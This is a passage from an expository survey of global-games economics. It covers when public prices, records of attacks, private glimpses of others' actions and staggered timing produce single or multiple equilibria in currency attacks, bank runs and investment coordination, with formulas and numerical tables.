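This could not happen with an ordinary demand curve, because people would buy less at a higher price. Here a higher price also makes players less inclined to attack, which raises the payout. If this effect is strong enough, demand rises with the price over some range, and the demand curve can cross the supply curve three times. Angeletos and Werning note that earlier models with several possible prices relied on uninformed traders, who misread heavy buying as good news about a payout that did not depend on the price. In their model all traders have the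 same quality of information, and the price matters because it helps them predict the attack. They report that Emre Ozdenoren and Kathy Yuan found a similar result in a model where the coordination game takes place within the market.

The conditions can be compared by the public information that players end up with:

| What everyone sees | Noise as a signal of θ (σ_p) | Several equilibria when | What can differ for the same θ and η |
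|---|---|---|---|
| A signal of θ with fixed precision | σ_p | σ_x > 2.51σ_p² | The response to the signal |
| A record of the attack | σ_xσ_ε | σ_ε²σ_x < 0.399 | The record |
| The price of an asset that pays θ | γσ_εσ_x² | σ_ε²σ_x³ < 0.399/γ² | The response to the price |
| The price of an asset that pays more if fewer attack | γσ_εσ_x | σ_ε²σ_x < 0.399/γ² | The price |

### Does the result survive other kinds of market?

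In all these models, more precise private signals make the public signal more precise too. This leads to multiple equilibria in the limit only if the variance of the public signal, σ_p², shrinks faster than the standard deviation of the private signals, σ_x. Some ordinary features of markets keep σ_p² from shrinking that fast.

Angeletos and Werning themselves give an example in which the asset pays θ plus an amount that nobody can predict, with standard deviation σ_f. Even a trader who knows θ almost exactly faces some risk and so takes only a limited position. The unpredictable supply therefore keeps moving the price, and σ_p cannot fall below γσ_εσ_f², however good the private information is. Once σ_x is small enough, players rely on their own signals and the equilibrium is unique again.

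With γ = 1, σ_ε = 1 and σ_f = 0.3, there are several equilibria when σ_x is between about 0.02 and 0.49, and only one outside that range. Without the unpredictable part of the payout, there would be several whenever σ_x was below 0.74. The equilibrium in this example is unique in the limit, but that is of little practical use because players would have to know θ to within about 0.02.

If the asset's payout depends on the attack, the same unpredictable component does not restore uniqueness in the limit, because more precise signals make the size of the attack, and hence the payout, more sensitive to θ. This sensitivity eventually outweighs the noise that the component adds.

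Trading costs have similar effects. In their 2004 draft, Angeletos and Werning consider traders who do not mind risk but whose trading costs rise with the square of their position. Better information no longer leads these traders to take much larger positions, because cost rather than risk limits how much they trade. With very precise private information, there is one equilibrium if the asset pays θ, but there are again several if the payout depends on the attack.

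*Market microstructure, information aggregation and equilibrium uniqueness in a global game* (Challe and Chrétien, 2018) shows that the way people trade also affects how likely several equilibria are. Traders in Angeletos and Werning's market submit full demand schedules, which state how much they would buy at every possible price. In the market described in a 2015 version of the paper, informed traders can instead place market orders, which fix the quantity before the trader knows the price. Competitive market makers then set the price. Because traders who place market orders might have to pay more than they expected, they trade less aggressively on their private information. The price then incorporates that information more slowly, which makes several equilibria less likely and can make the outcome for the whole economy more predictable.

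### When the price changes the payoffs

In the models so far, the price gives players information but does not change the cost of attacking or the strength of the status quo. Interest rates can change both during an attack on a currency. Speculators borrow the domestic currency to buy foreign assets, so a higher domestic interest rate makes an attack more expensive. It may also hurt domestic banks and make the central bank more willing to give up the peg.

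Tarashev (2003), in *Currency crises and the informational role of interest rates*, built a model in which both effects occur. The interest rate adjusts until demand for domestic bonds equals a random supply. The central bank devalues if the pressure from the interest rate, multiplied by a weight w, plus the outflow of reserves exceeds a limit that rises with θ. When private signals are very precise, there is one equilibrium if and only if w is below 2 and the variance of the supply shock is at least

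w²/(4 − w²).

For w = 1, that is a variance of one third.

Tarashev's model has a unique equilibrium even though the interest rate, like a record of the attack, is a public signal of θ with noise proportional to σ_x. In Angeletos and Werning's model, such a signal leads to several equilibria when σ_x is small. But in Tarashev's model, a higher interest rate also attracts money into domestic bonds, which brings reserves back to the central bank. This relieves some of the pressure the rate creates, so the expectation of a devaluation is less able to cause one. Uniqueness in this model therefore depends on payoffs as well as on what players know.

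In *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, Tsyvinski, Mukherji and Hellwig (2006) also let the market determine the interest rate and gave traders noisy private signals, but they found several equilibria except in special cases. They concluded that the uniqueness results from global games do not apply to currency crises in which markets set the interest rate. The working paper by Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005) gives the conditions more fully. Several equilibria can arise whether high interest rates or a loss of reserves triggers the devaluation, if the supply of domestic bonds responds strongly enough to the interest rate and shocks to that supply are small.

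This conclusion and Tarashev's are largely compatible because they hold under different conditions. He finds a unique equilibrium when supply shocks are large, and in his model the supply of bonds doesn't respond to the interest rate. Which model fits a given crisis depends on how the central bank runs the bond market. If it issues or buys bonds to steady the interest rate, it changes both how supply responds and what speculators can learn from the rate. Market prices therefore don't always restore multiple equilibria, nor do small private errors always remove them.

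### Less noise can mean more volatility

Even when the game has only one equilibrium, an error in a public signal can determine whether the status quo falls. Angeletos and Werning call this nonfundamental volatility, meaning that the outcome varies while θ stays the same.

For a given common error η, the status quo falls when θ is below

θ̂(η) = Φ( √(1 + σ_x²/σ_p²) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c) + (σ_x/σ_p) η ).

The effect of the common error therefore depends on σ_x/σ_p. If the noise in the public signal is fixed, more precise private information lowers this ratio, and the error matters less. If the public signal is the price of an asset that pays θ, the ratio is 1/(γσ_εσ_x), so more precise private information raises it, and the error matters more.

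The table shows the threshold for c = 0.5 when η is one standard deviation in either direction. Each case has only one equilibrium.

| Private noise | Public signal with fixed noise (σ_p = 1) | Price of an asset that pays θ (γ = 1, σ_ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| σ_x = 2 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| σ_x = 1 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| σ_x = 0.8 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.11 to 0.89 |

At θ = 0.75, for example, a supply shock of one standard deviation can bring down the status quo when traders are better informed (σ_x = 0.8) but not when they are poorly informed (σ_x = 2), even though the price is a much more accurate guide to θ when they are better informed.

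For a public record of the attack, the ratio σ_x/σ_p is 1/σ_ε, so the common error matters more when the record is more accurate, and private precision has no effect on how much it matters. With c = 0.5 and σ_x = 0.5, there is one equilibrium at both σ_ε = 2 and σ_ε = 1. Reducing σ_ε from 2 to 1 widens the range of thresholds from 0.31–0.69 to 0.16–0.84. The typical error halves, but players give the record four times as much weight relative to their own signals, so the typical effect of the error doubles.

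Prices do not always become more volatile when outcomes do. If the asset pays θ, less noise of either kind keeps the price closer to θ, even as the survival of the status quo becomes more sensitive to supply shocks. A stable price therefore does not guarantee a stable currency peg. If the payout depends on the attack, less noise in supply brings the price closer to the payout, but it also makes the attack, and therefore the payout, respond more strongly to each shock. Angeletos and Werning found numerically that the overall effect can be a more volatile price, again with only one equilibrium.

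## When do private glimpses of others' actions bring back several equilibria?

Grafenhofer and Kuhle found that sufficiently precise private glimpses of the attack can bring back several equilibria, even though no two players see the same thing. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) reports a similar result for precise private signals of other players' signals. A published withdrawal figure can also bring back several equilibria, but it gives every depositor the same information.

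As before, the equilibria are steady states, players start from a uniform prior, and their errors are independent.

### One glimpse of the attack's lead

In the simplest version, each player's only signal is the noisy glimpse from the queue example,

z_i = A − θ + σ_z ε_i.

Call A − θ the attack's lead, and write it as u. The attack succeeds when the lead is positive. Players attack when their glimpse is above a cutoff z*, so the share attacking is

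A = Φ((u − z*)/σ_z).

Since θ = A − u, this gives

θ = Φ((u − z*)/σ_z) − u.

For any lead u, the equation gives the one value of θ at which players would produce that lead. As u rises, the last term lowers θ one for one, while the Φ term raises it at a rate of φ/σ_z, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at (u − z*)/σ_z. That height is at most 0.399. If σ_z is larger than 0.399, θ therefore falls throughout as u rises, and each θ has one lead and one attack size. If σ_z is smaller, θ falls, rises and falls again, so three different attack sizes fit some values of θ. This happens when the precision α_z exceeds 2π, about 6.28.

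The ratio φ/σ_z also measures how much an increase in attackers leads others to attack. When about half the players near the cutoff are attacking and σ_z = 0.5, an extra ten percentage points of attackers leads about eight more percentage points to attack, and the increase dies out. With σ_z = 0.3, it leads about thirteen more to attack, and the increase grows.

The table shows the attack sizes that fit each θ when σ_z = 0.2 and z* = 0.

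| Strength of the status quo | Small attack | Middle attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.3 | – | – | almost 100% |
| θ = 0.4 | 3% | 29% | 99.9% |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% |
| θ = 0.6 | 0.1% | 71% | 97% |
| θ = 0.7 | almost 0% | – | – |

Three sizes exist for θ between about 0.355 and 0.645. In that range the large attack succeeds and the small one fails.

The middle attack is fragile, as it is with a public record. At θ = 0.5, repeated adjustment would turn an attack of 51% into one of 99% in eight rounds, and an attack of 49% into one of 1%. The middle attack also grows as the status quo gets stronger, although people who want to win would be expected to attack less. Grafenhofer and Kuhle build their equilibria from the small and large attacks only.

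A threshold of 0.399 allows for large errors, since a typical glimpse at that level is wrong by 40 percentage points. But the glimpse is unusually helpful because it measures the difference between the size of the attack and the strength of the status quo, which determines whether the attack succeeds. A real depositor sees a queue and must judge the bank's reserves separately.

### Each equilibrium has its own cutoff

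Several possible attack sizes at a given cutoff are not enough to guarantee several equilibria, because the marginal player, whose glimpse is exactly z*, must also be indifferent. This requires the probability that the lead is positive to equal c.

Suppose c = 0.5, and players expect the large attack whenever θ is below some point t and the small attack whenever it is above. The marginal player is indifferent if the two are equally likely. With a uniform prior and symmetric errors, this happens when z* lies midway between the leads just below and just above t. With σ_z = 0.2, the attack drops from 99.3% to 0.7% at t, so those leads are 0.993 − t and 0.007 − t, and the cutoff is

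z* = 0.5 − t.

| The status quo falls when θ is below | Cutoff for attacking | Smallest lead of a successful attack | Smallest shortfall of a failed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.2 | z* = 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| t = 0.5 | z* = 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| t = 0.8 | z* = −0.3 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

In the equilibrium with t = 0.8, a player joins even if the attack seems to be falling short by 0.25. Failed attacks in that equilibrium fall short by at least 0.79, so a small apparent shortfall is more likely to be a misjudged success. In the equilibrium with t = 0.2, a player who sees an apparent lead of 0.25 stays at home, because a small apparent lead is more likely to be a misjudged failure. A status quo with strength 0.5 falls in the first equilibrium and survives in the second. Every t from about 0.01 to 0.99 gives an equilibrium, so there is a continuum of them.

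Grafenhofer and Kuhle's own proof uses a different argument, and one step does not hold as written. They choose an attack size for each θ and cutoff, then raise the cutoff until the marginal player's chance of success passes c. If the chance jumps over c, they treat the jump as an equilibrium. But in an equilibrium the pattern of attacks is fixed, so the chance of success changes smoothly with a player's glimpse, and players on one side of the jump would prefer the other action. The jump disappears if the point where the attack switches from large to small moves with the cutoff, so their conclusion is correct that there are several equilibria for every cost between 0 and 1 when α_z exceeds 2π.

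The differences between these equilibria do not always affect the status quo. Repeating the calculation at other costs and noise levels gives the following ranges.

| Noise in the glimpses | Possible values of t when c = 0.5 | Costs at which t can take a wide range of values |
|---|---|---|
| σ_z = 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| σ_z = 0.3 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| σ_z = 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
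| σ_z = 0.39 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.496 to 0.504 |
| σ_z = 0.4 | only 0.5 | none |

At σ_z = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the status quo collapses in all equilibria of this kind if its strength is below about 0.97. The equilibria differ in how many people join attacks on a status quo stronger than 1, which fail however many join. Because c is low, many people attack even when they will probably lose. For c = 0.3, it is therefore at a σ_z of about 0.3, not 0.399, that the survival of the status quo starts to depend on which equilibrium is played.

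### Why poor glimpses leave only one

*Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, states that imprecise information about actions leaves a single equilibrium, as do Grafenhofer and Kuhle's 2021 draft and the abstract of their 2022 article. The 2021 draft proves that precise information leads to several equilibria, but not that imprecise information leaves only one. For glimpses of the lead, a short argument proves the second claim.

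Whatever pattern of attacks players expect, a higher glimpse makes a positive lead more likely. The best response is therefore always a cutoff, and the argument need only show that one cutoff works. Suppose σ_z is above 0.399, so that each lead corresponds to one θ. Because every θ is equally likely beforehand, the density of the lead is proportional to the rate at which θ changes with it:

1 − φ((u − z*)/σ_z)/σ_z.

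This expression is positive everywhere. Multiplying it by φ((u − z*)/σ_z), the likelihood of a glimpse of exactly z*, gives the marginal player's belief about u. Both factors depend only on u − z*, so if the cutoff rises by 0.1, the marginal player's whole belief about the lead moves up by 0.1, and the chance of a positive lead rises. That chance climbs from 0 to 1 as z* goes from very low to very high, so it equals c exactly once. When σ_z is below 0.399, the expression is negative for leads near z*, and the argument fails.

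The equilibrium is unique but differs from the one in the benchmark game. In the benchmark, a marginal player considers every attack size equally likely, and the status quo falls when the fundamental is below 1 − c. Here, the marginal player's density for an attack of size A is proportional to 1 − φ(Φ⁻¹(A))/σ_z, which is lowest at A = 1/2. With σ_z = 0.5, an attack by half the players is a fifth as likely as one by nearly everybody or nearly nobody, because players who watch each other seldom stay evenly divided.

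Suppose c = 0.3 and σ_z = 0.5. If the threshold below which the status quo collapses were 0.7, as in the benchmark, the marginal player would put the chance of success at 39%, well above the cost. More players would attack, and the threshold would have to rise until that chance fell to 30%.

| Noise in the glimpses | The status quo falls below (c = 0.3) | The status quo falls below (c = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
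| Very large | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| σ_z = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| σ_z = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| σ_z = 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Mutual observation thus makes attacks succeed more often when the cost of attacking is low and less often when it is high, even if the observations are too imprecise to create several equilibria. It also makes the outcome more sensitive to policies that change this cost. Raising the cost from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the threshold by 0.4 in the benchmark game and by more than 0.6 when σ_z = 0.5.

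### Separate signals of the bank and the queue

Grafenhofer and Kuhle also study players who receive one private signal of the fundamental, x_i = θ + ε_i^x, and another of the attack, y_i = A + ε_i^y. In the easiest case, the size of the error ε_i^y never exceeds some bound below one half. For example, players might misjudge the attack by at most 40 percentage points.

For any t between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone attacks when θ is below t and nobody attacks otherwise. Glimpses of the attack lie between 0.6 and 1.4 when everyone attacks and between −0.4 and 0.4 when nobody does, so every player can tell which case has occurred. A player who sees at least 0.6 knows that everyone is attacking and that θ is below t, so joining the attack pays. A player who sees at most 0.4 knows that nobody else is attacking and that θ is at least t, so staying away is best. Because this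 holds for every t between 0 and 1, there is a continuum of equilibria.

This proof does not use the cost of attacking or the precision of x_i. Players ignore their own information about the bank because the actions they observe already reveal everything relevant.

The proof also shows why the contagion argument from the benchmark game fails here. That argument starts from players who would attack whatever the others did, and this game has no such players. A player whose signal of θ is so low that the bank seems doomed may still see an empty street. If the bank really were doomed, everyone would be queuing, so the player concludes that the low signal was a mistake and stays at home.

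Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so some players will see a large attack when nobody is attacking. Grafenhofer and Kuhle show that several equilibria survive if such mistakes are rare enough. In their conditions, δ is the share of players who may act against the majority, γ is the error allowed in a glimpse, and ξ is the margin for the signal of θ. F_x(ξ) is the probability that this signal overstates θ by less than ξ, and F_y(γ) is the probability that the glimpse overstates the attack by less than γ. Suppose that at least 1 − δ of the players attack when θ is below t, and at most δ attack when it is above. This pattern sustains itself if two conditions hold.

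- Enough players must see the situation correctly: F_x(ξ) · F_y(γ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- A player who glimpses a large attack must find attacking worthwhile, even if the signal of θ is as high as t + ξ. This holds if R · F_x(ξ)/(1 − F_x(ξ)) ≤ (1 − c)/c, where R compares how likely the glimpse is under a small attack and under a large one, in the worst case.

The numbers must also satisfy 3δ + 2γ < 1, which keeps the large and small attacks far enough apart.

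With δ = 0.2, γ = 0.1, c = 0.5 and ξ chosen so that F_x(ξ) = 0.99, players treat a glimpse of 0.7 or more as a large attack. A glimpse of exactly 0.7 is the hardest to interpret, because it could come from an attack of 0.2 with an error of 0.5, or from an attack of 1 with an error of −0.3. For normal errors, this gives R = exp(−0.08/σ_y²). The second condition becomes 99R ≤ 1, so σ_y can be at most 0.13. The first becomes Φ(0.1/σ_y) ≥ 0.808, so σ_y can be at most 0.115. A standard deviation of 0.11 meets both conditions, and there is then an equilibrium for each t between 0.3 and 0.7.

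This limit does not depend on σ_x. If players know more about the bank, ξ can shrink in proportion and F_x(ξ) stays at 0.99.

When c is below 0.5, the proof's second condition is too weak. It guarantees that players who see a small attack assign failure a probability of at least c, but they prefer to abstain only if that probability is at least 1 − c. Using the smaller of (1 − c)/c and c/(1 − c) on the condition's right-hand side corrects this, and at c = 0.3 a σ_y of 0.11 still suffices.

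Grafenhofer and Kuhle's method for finding the equilibrium also has a gap. They start from a guess about the attack, work out the best response, then the best response to that, and so on. They show that the attack stays above 1 − δ or below δ in every round, and that some of the rounds approach a limit. But the rounds could do this without settling down, for instance by alternating between two patterns, so the limit is not necessarily an equilibrium. The gap does not affect the proof for bounded errors or the equilibria with a single glimpse of the lead, because one can write those equilibria down and check them directly.

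The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so multiplicity does not end at 0.11. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.23 and F_x(ξ) = 0.98, for example, they hold for σ_y as high as 0.165. Grafenhofer and Kuhle do not work out how noisy separate signals have to be before only one equilibrium remains.

### The scale on which players see the attack

Grafenhofer and Kuhle use the stretched scale of the public record, Φ⁻¹(A), to measure how well signals of θ help players predict each other. In the benchmark game, Φ⁻¹(A) equals (x* − θ)/σ_x. A player who calculates (x* − x_i)/σ_x therefore estimates Φ⁻¹(A) with a standard normal error, so the precision of the estimate is 1 whatever σ_x is.

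Suppose that each player also has a private glimpse on this scale, y_i = Φ⁻¹(A) + σ_y ε_i, with precision α_y = 1/σ_y². Grafenhofer and Kuhle do not solve this case, but for equilibria in which all signals of θ are normally distributed, the calculation is short. Let κ² be the precision with which players know θ after combining everything they have seen. If they attack when their combined estimate is low enough, Φ⁻¹(A) changes by κ for each unit of θ. A glimpse of it is then a signal of θ with precision α_yκ². Adding the original signal gives a new precision of

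α_x + α_yκ².

Now let players respond to each other repeatedly, starting with only their own signals of θ. With σ_x = 0.1, so that α_x = 100, and α_y = 0.5, the precision goes from 100 to 150, 175 and 187.5, and settles at 200. With α_y = 2, it goes from 100 to 300, 700 and 1,500, and never settles. In general, a steady state requires

κ² = α_x/(1 − α_y),

which is positive and finite only if α_y is below 1. The game is then the benchmark game with better private information about θ, and the status quo falls below 1 − c.

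The limit is 1 because, in any equilibrium of this kind, a player's total information about Φ⁻¹(A) has a precision of exactly 1, for the same reason as in the benchmark game. The glimpse contributes α_y of this precision and the signal of θ contributes the rest. If α_y is 1 or more, nothing is left for the signal of θ to contribute, so no such equilibrium exists.

Near an even split, the limit of σ_y = 1 on the stretched scale and the limit of 0.399 on the share itself describe the same amount of noise, because one unit on the stretched scale there corresponds to 0.399 in the share. When 99% of players attack, however, one unit corresponds to less than three percentage points, so players can distinguish very large attacks much better from a glimpse on the stretched scale than from a glimpse of the share itself.

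The stretched scale puts an attack by nobody at minus infinity and an attack by everybody at plus infinity, so no finite error can obscure either. If everyone attacks below some t between 0 and 1 and nobody attacks above it, each player can see which has happened, however large σ_y is. Every such t gives an equilibrium, even when α_y is below 1. The calculation with κ leaves these equilibria out because their signals are not normally distributed. However, they require unanimity. If 1% of the population never attacked, the largest possible attack would be at 2.33 on the stretched scale, where an error could obscure it.

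A limit on noise therefore means little unless we also specify what people observe. Being able to tell a full square from an empty one may be enough for several equilibria, even if observers cannot tell 40% from 60%.

### What if players share some information?

The uniform prior leaves out anything depositors already know in common about their bank. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) replaces the uniform prior in the benchmark game with a normal one of precision τ and shows that there is one cutoff equilibrium if τ is below √(2πβ), where β is the precision of the private signals. *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta, 2001) gives the same condition for an investment game with a standard normal prior, where it becomes σ < √(2π). Both results match the earlier condition for a public signal.

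When players glimpse the attack's lead, a prior has different effects above and below the threshold. The equation linking θ to the attack size does not involve the prior, so if σ_z is below 0.399, some values of θ are still consistent with three attack sizes. The prior changes only the cutoff at which players are indifferent. Unless the prior makes one outcome nearly certain, several equilibria remain.

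The uniqueness argument for noisier glimpses depends much more on the uniform prior. It required the marginal player's belief about the lead to move in step with z*, but a prior centred on a particular θ makes that belief move less. With σ_z = 0.5 and c = 0.5, for example, there is one equilibrium under the uniform prior, but there are at least three under a normal prior centred on θ = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The threshold of 0.399 therefore applies only when players share no prior information about the status quo. If they share some, there can be several equilibria even when σ_z is above 0.399.

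Several equilibria can also arise when players do not observe each other's actions. Lukyanov and Yosifov find exactly three cutoff equilibria in such a model of a currency attack, even though players share almost no information about θ. The cause is a large investor who may secretly defend the peg, but does so only when the defence is likely to decide the outcome.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. People who watch the same square from the same side, or the same video clip, tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the glimpse of the lead becomes

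z_i = A − θ + η + σ_z ε_i,

where the error η is the same for everybody. Players respond to this as if the strength of the status quo were θ − η. For a given θ and η, several attack sizes are possible under the same condition as before, σ_z < 0.399, with σ_z measuring only the separate part of the error. With a uniform prior, the uniqueness argument also carries over when σ_z is larger. What matters for the number of equilibria is how much people's impressions differ from each other. A crowd whose members all overestimate its size by 30 points can have several equilibria, while one whose members are right on average but disagree widely may have only one.

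A shared error can still change the outcome when the equilibrium is unique. With σ_z = 0.5, c = 0.5 and θ = 0.6, about 23% of players attack if there is no shared error, and the status quo survives. If everyone overestimates the lead by 0.2, about 77% attack and the status quo falls.

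## What if the observed choices were made earlier and cannot be undone?

Suppose a bank's customers cannot see today's queue, but know roughly how many people withdrew their money yesterday. Those withdrawals still matter, because the cash has gone and the people who took it may have known something about the bank. But nothing anyone does today can change yesterday's total, so seeing the run grow can no longer make more people join it. There can still be several equilibria, depending mainly on how many people moved first and whether everyone who moves later sees the same figures.

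### A past total is a signal of the fundamental

Let a share λ of players choose in an early round and the rest in a late one. Early players have only their private signals and attack when these are below a cutoff, x₁*. The share of them who attack is

A₁ = Φ((x₁* − θ)/σ_x),

which takes a single value for each θ, because individual errors cancel out in a large crowd. Each late player has the usual private signal of θ and also a private look at the early share, on the stretched scale used before:

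y_i = Φ⁻¹(A₁) + σ_y ε_i.

A late player who knows x₁* can convert y_i into a signal of θ with noise σ_xσ_y. In terms of precision, with α_y = 1/σ_y², the late player's total information about θ rises from α_x to

α_x + α_xα_y.

When players observed an attack in progress, each response changed what other players observed, so this process might never settle. It stops after one step when the observed choices are in the past, because the early players do not respond to the late ones.

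Late players are therefore in the same position as players in the benchmark game who have better private signals. In that game, the share who attack at the critical θ* is one minus the probability of success that makes the marginal player indifferent. If attacking costs c in both rounds, that share is 1 − c in each group. The status quo then falls when θ is below 1 − c, for any values of λ, σ_x and σ_y.

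The late players do make fewer mistakes. With c = 0.3, σ_x = 0.1 and σ_y = 0.5, the threshold is 0.7. At θ = 0.8 the attack fails, and about 32% of early players join it, compared with only 4% of late players.

### Choosing when to act

Most people can choose whether to move early or wait. In Dasgupta's model, investors choose between a safe asset and a risky project that succeeds only if a large enough share of them invest in it. Investing corresponds to attacking, and θ to the share needed. Investments are final, but anyone who doesn't invest at the first of two dates can still do so at the second, after getting a private, noisy signal of how many others have invested. If the project succeeds, an early investor gains 1 − c and a late one gains 1 − d − c, where d is the cost of delay. If it fails, both lose c.

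Dasgupta proves that only one cutoff equilibrium exists when noise is small enough, and compares four ways of timing the choices. The table gives the largest θ at which the project succeeds as noise vanishes, with c = 0.3 and d = 0.35.

| When players choose | Formula for θ* | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever they like | 1 − c²/((c + d)(1 − d)) | 0.79 |
| All at the early date | 1 − c | 0.70 |
| Half assigned to each date | 1 − ½c − ½c/(1 − d) | 0.62 |
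| All at the late date | 1 − c/(1 − d) | 0.54 |

Late investors need a success probability of c/(1 − d) to break even, which is higher than c because their reward is smaller. Assigning people to dates gives the average result of the two simultaneous games. Letting people choose their date gives a better result than either game.

To derive the formula for free timing, suppose late players can observe the early share almost perfectly, so that waiting reveals whether the project will succeed. If the probability of success is P, investing now is worth P − c. Waiting is worth P(1 − d − c), since someone who waits gets the smaller reward but avoids the failures. These values are equal when P = c/(c + d), so at θ* a share d/(c + d) invests early. Everyone else waits, and a share 1 − c/(1 − d) of them then invests. The next table adds up the two groups for c = 0.3.

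| Cost of delay | Invest early | Wait, then invest | Largest θ at which the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.05 | 14% | 59% | 0.73 |
| d = 0.20 | 40% | 38% | 0.78 |
| d = 0.35 | 54% | 25% | 0.79 |
| d = 0.50 | 63% | 15% | 0.78 |
| d = 0.65 | 68% | 5% | 0.73 |

If waiting costs almost nothing, nearly everyone waits, so they play a simultaneous game at the late date. They play it at the early date if waiting costs almost 0.7, because waiting is then worthless. The threshold is 0.70 in both cases. An intermediate cost leads the more confident investors to go first, while some of the others still wait. The best cost is (1 − c)/2.

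No fixed assignment of people to dates can match this. Some people assigned to the early date will decline to invest and have no second chance, whereas with free timing they would wait and might invest later. But even free timing leads to too little early investment. Dasgupta shows that a planner who knew nothing about θ, but could tell people which cutoffs to use, would have more people invest early and would make success more likely.

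The advantage of a moderate cost of delay also depends on good private information. In Dasgupta's numerical examples, welfare is highest at a moderate cost when σ_x is 0.001 or 0.1. When σ_x is 0.5 or 1, early investors make so many mistakes that welfare is higher if waiting is nearly free.

Economists who study new technologies had often seen waiting as a problem, which they call the penguin effect, after penguins that wait at the water's edge for another to jump in first and show whether there are predators. Dasgupta contrasts his result with a 1997 model by Jay Pil Choi, in which the first user of a technology reveals its value to everyone else. Everyone then wants to go second, and firms may do better if they give up the option to wait. Dasgupta's model has so many players that no one's choice affects how much others learn, so they have no such temptation to free-ride. With only a few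 firms, Choi's concern seems more relevant.

### When watching is better than looking directly

Dasgupta's formulas hold only as the noise vanishes. *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game* (Qi 2022) allows any amount of noise in what people see of earlier choices. The return on investing is r, a measure of economic conditions, plus the share of people who invest. In a game with one round, people invest when they estimate r to be above −½, because the marginal investor expects half the others to invest. With two rounds, the cutoff is above −½ in the early round, because waiting brings information, and below −½ in the late round, because more people will have invested in total.

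An extra round improves coordination only because of what people learn in between. If they learn nothing, the extra round makes no difference, because someone who expects a profit takes it at once and someone who expects a loss has no reason to change their mind.

Qi also compares watching others with observing r a second time. Watching raises precision to α_x + α_xα_y, as above, while a second observation of r with an error of the same size raises it to α_x + α_y. Watching is therefore better whenever α_x is greater than 1. As with a public record, people's actions reveal more when those people are better informed. If σ_x = 0.1 and the additional error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a second observation reduces the standard deviation of a player's estimate from 0.1 to 0.098, while watching reduces it to 0.045.

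The errors are "the same size" only loosely, since one is in units of r and the other is on the stretched scale for shares. The condition α_x > 1 is meaningful because the payoffs make one unit of r worth as much as a change from nobody investing to everybody investing. The typical error in a private estimate has to be smaller than one unit of r, which is not very demanding.

Qi extends the model to any number of rounds and finds that each round multiplies precision by 1 + α_y. Only the first multiplication is exact, because the derivation treats people who are still waiting as a random sample of the population, when they are the ones whose earlier signals were discouraging. Suppose α_y = 1 and the cutoffs in both rounds happen to equal the true r. The formula implies that half of those who waited will invest in the second round, but the correct share is a quarter. The two-round equilibrium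 is still unique after this correction, because the total invested still rises with r. In later rounds, however, what people see is no longer a normally distributed signal of r, so the formula for precision does not apply.

### What could still produce several equilibria

Dasgupta and Qi both prove uniqueness only among cutoff equilibria. This is a weaker result than in the benchmark game, where the contagion argument from the extremes also ruled out every other kind of behaviour. That argument does not carry over, because what late players can infer from a past total depends on the rule that early players followed. If early players attacked only when their signals fell within some middle band, the same early share could be consistent with two different values of θ, and late players would respond to it differently. Dasgupta leaves open whether equilibria of this kind exist. Nobody seems to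 have found a natural example, and one would expect people to use cutoffs.

The payoffs in these models also depend equally on early and late players. If an investment pays off only when many others invest at the same date, people have to coordinate on when to invest as well as whether to invest. There may then be one equilibrium in which everyone invests early and another in which everyone invests late. Heidhues and Melissas, in *Equilibria in a Dynamic Global Game*, study cases in which people benefit more from others who invest in the same period than from those who invest in another. Depending on the form of this cohort effect, their model has either a single outcome or, for some parameter values, several equilibria.

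### When everyone sees the same record

So far, each late player has observed the early choices separately. In Angeletos and Werning's version with early and late movers, the late movers all see the same noisy record of the early attack, and there are again several equilibria even though the early choices are final.

As before, the record works like a public signal of θ with noise σ_xσ_ε. Repeating the earlier calculation with a share λ of early movers shows that the late movers have only one possible response to each record if

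σ_ε²σ_x ≥ 0.399(1 − λ).

When the noise is below this threshold, they can have several responses. If λ is close to zero, the threshold is the same as for a record of an attack in progress. A larger λ makes several responses less likely, because fewer people are left to coordinate.

For example, suppose a tenth of players move early, with c = 0.5, σ_x = 0.1 and σ_ε = 1. Early players attack when their signals are below 0.5, and the record shows that half of them attacked, which suggests that θ is about 0.5. The late players can then bring down the status quo whenever θ is below 0.9, or only when θ is below 0.1. If they use a coin toss to select either the highest or the lowest threshold, an early player with a signal of exactly 0.5 is indifferent, so the early cutoff is consistent with the late players' behavior. If each late player instead observed the early share privately, with the same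 amount of noise, the only threshold would be 0.5.

Qi reaches the same conclusion about public observation: several cutoff equilibria appear once private signals are precise enough.

This matters for Dasgupta's advice to governments. He suggests that a government borrowing for a risky project might sell its bonds in two stages and announce how many investors took part in the first, so that cautious investors can wait and learn. But an official announcement is a public signal. If it is accurate, buyers in the second stage know almost exactly how many more of them the project needs, and know that the others know it, so they may all buy or all stay away. Dasgupta's formulas instead use the limit in which private observations of the early share become almost perfect. At that limit, as with almost perfect private signals of θ, the small remaining private error keeps the equilibrium unique.

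Exact public knowledge of past choices does not make a single equilibrium harder to obtain if those choices reveal nothing about θ. *Uncertainty, Co-ordination and Path Dependence* (Lee and Mason, 2006) studies two groups that act one after the other. Everyone sees the same signals of θ, so early choices show late players only how much of the required total is already in place. The players differ in how much they value the action for its own sake, and there is one equilibrium if their shared uncertainty about θ is large enough. Spreading the choices over two dates does not change how much uncertainty is required. If a new signal of θ arrives between the dates, less uncertainty is required, because early players are then less sure of what late players will do.

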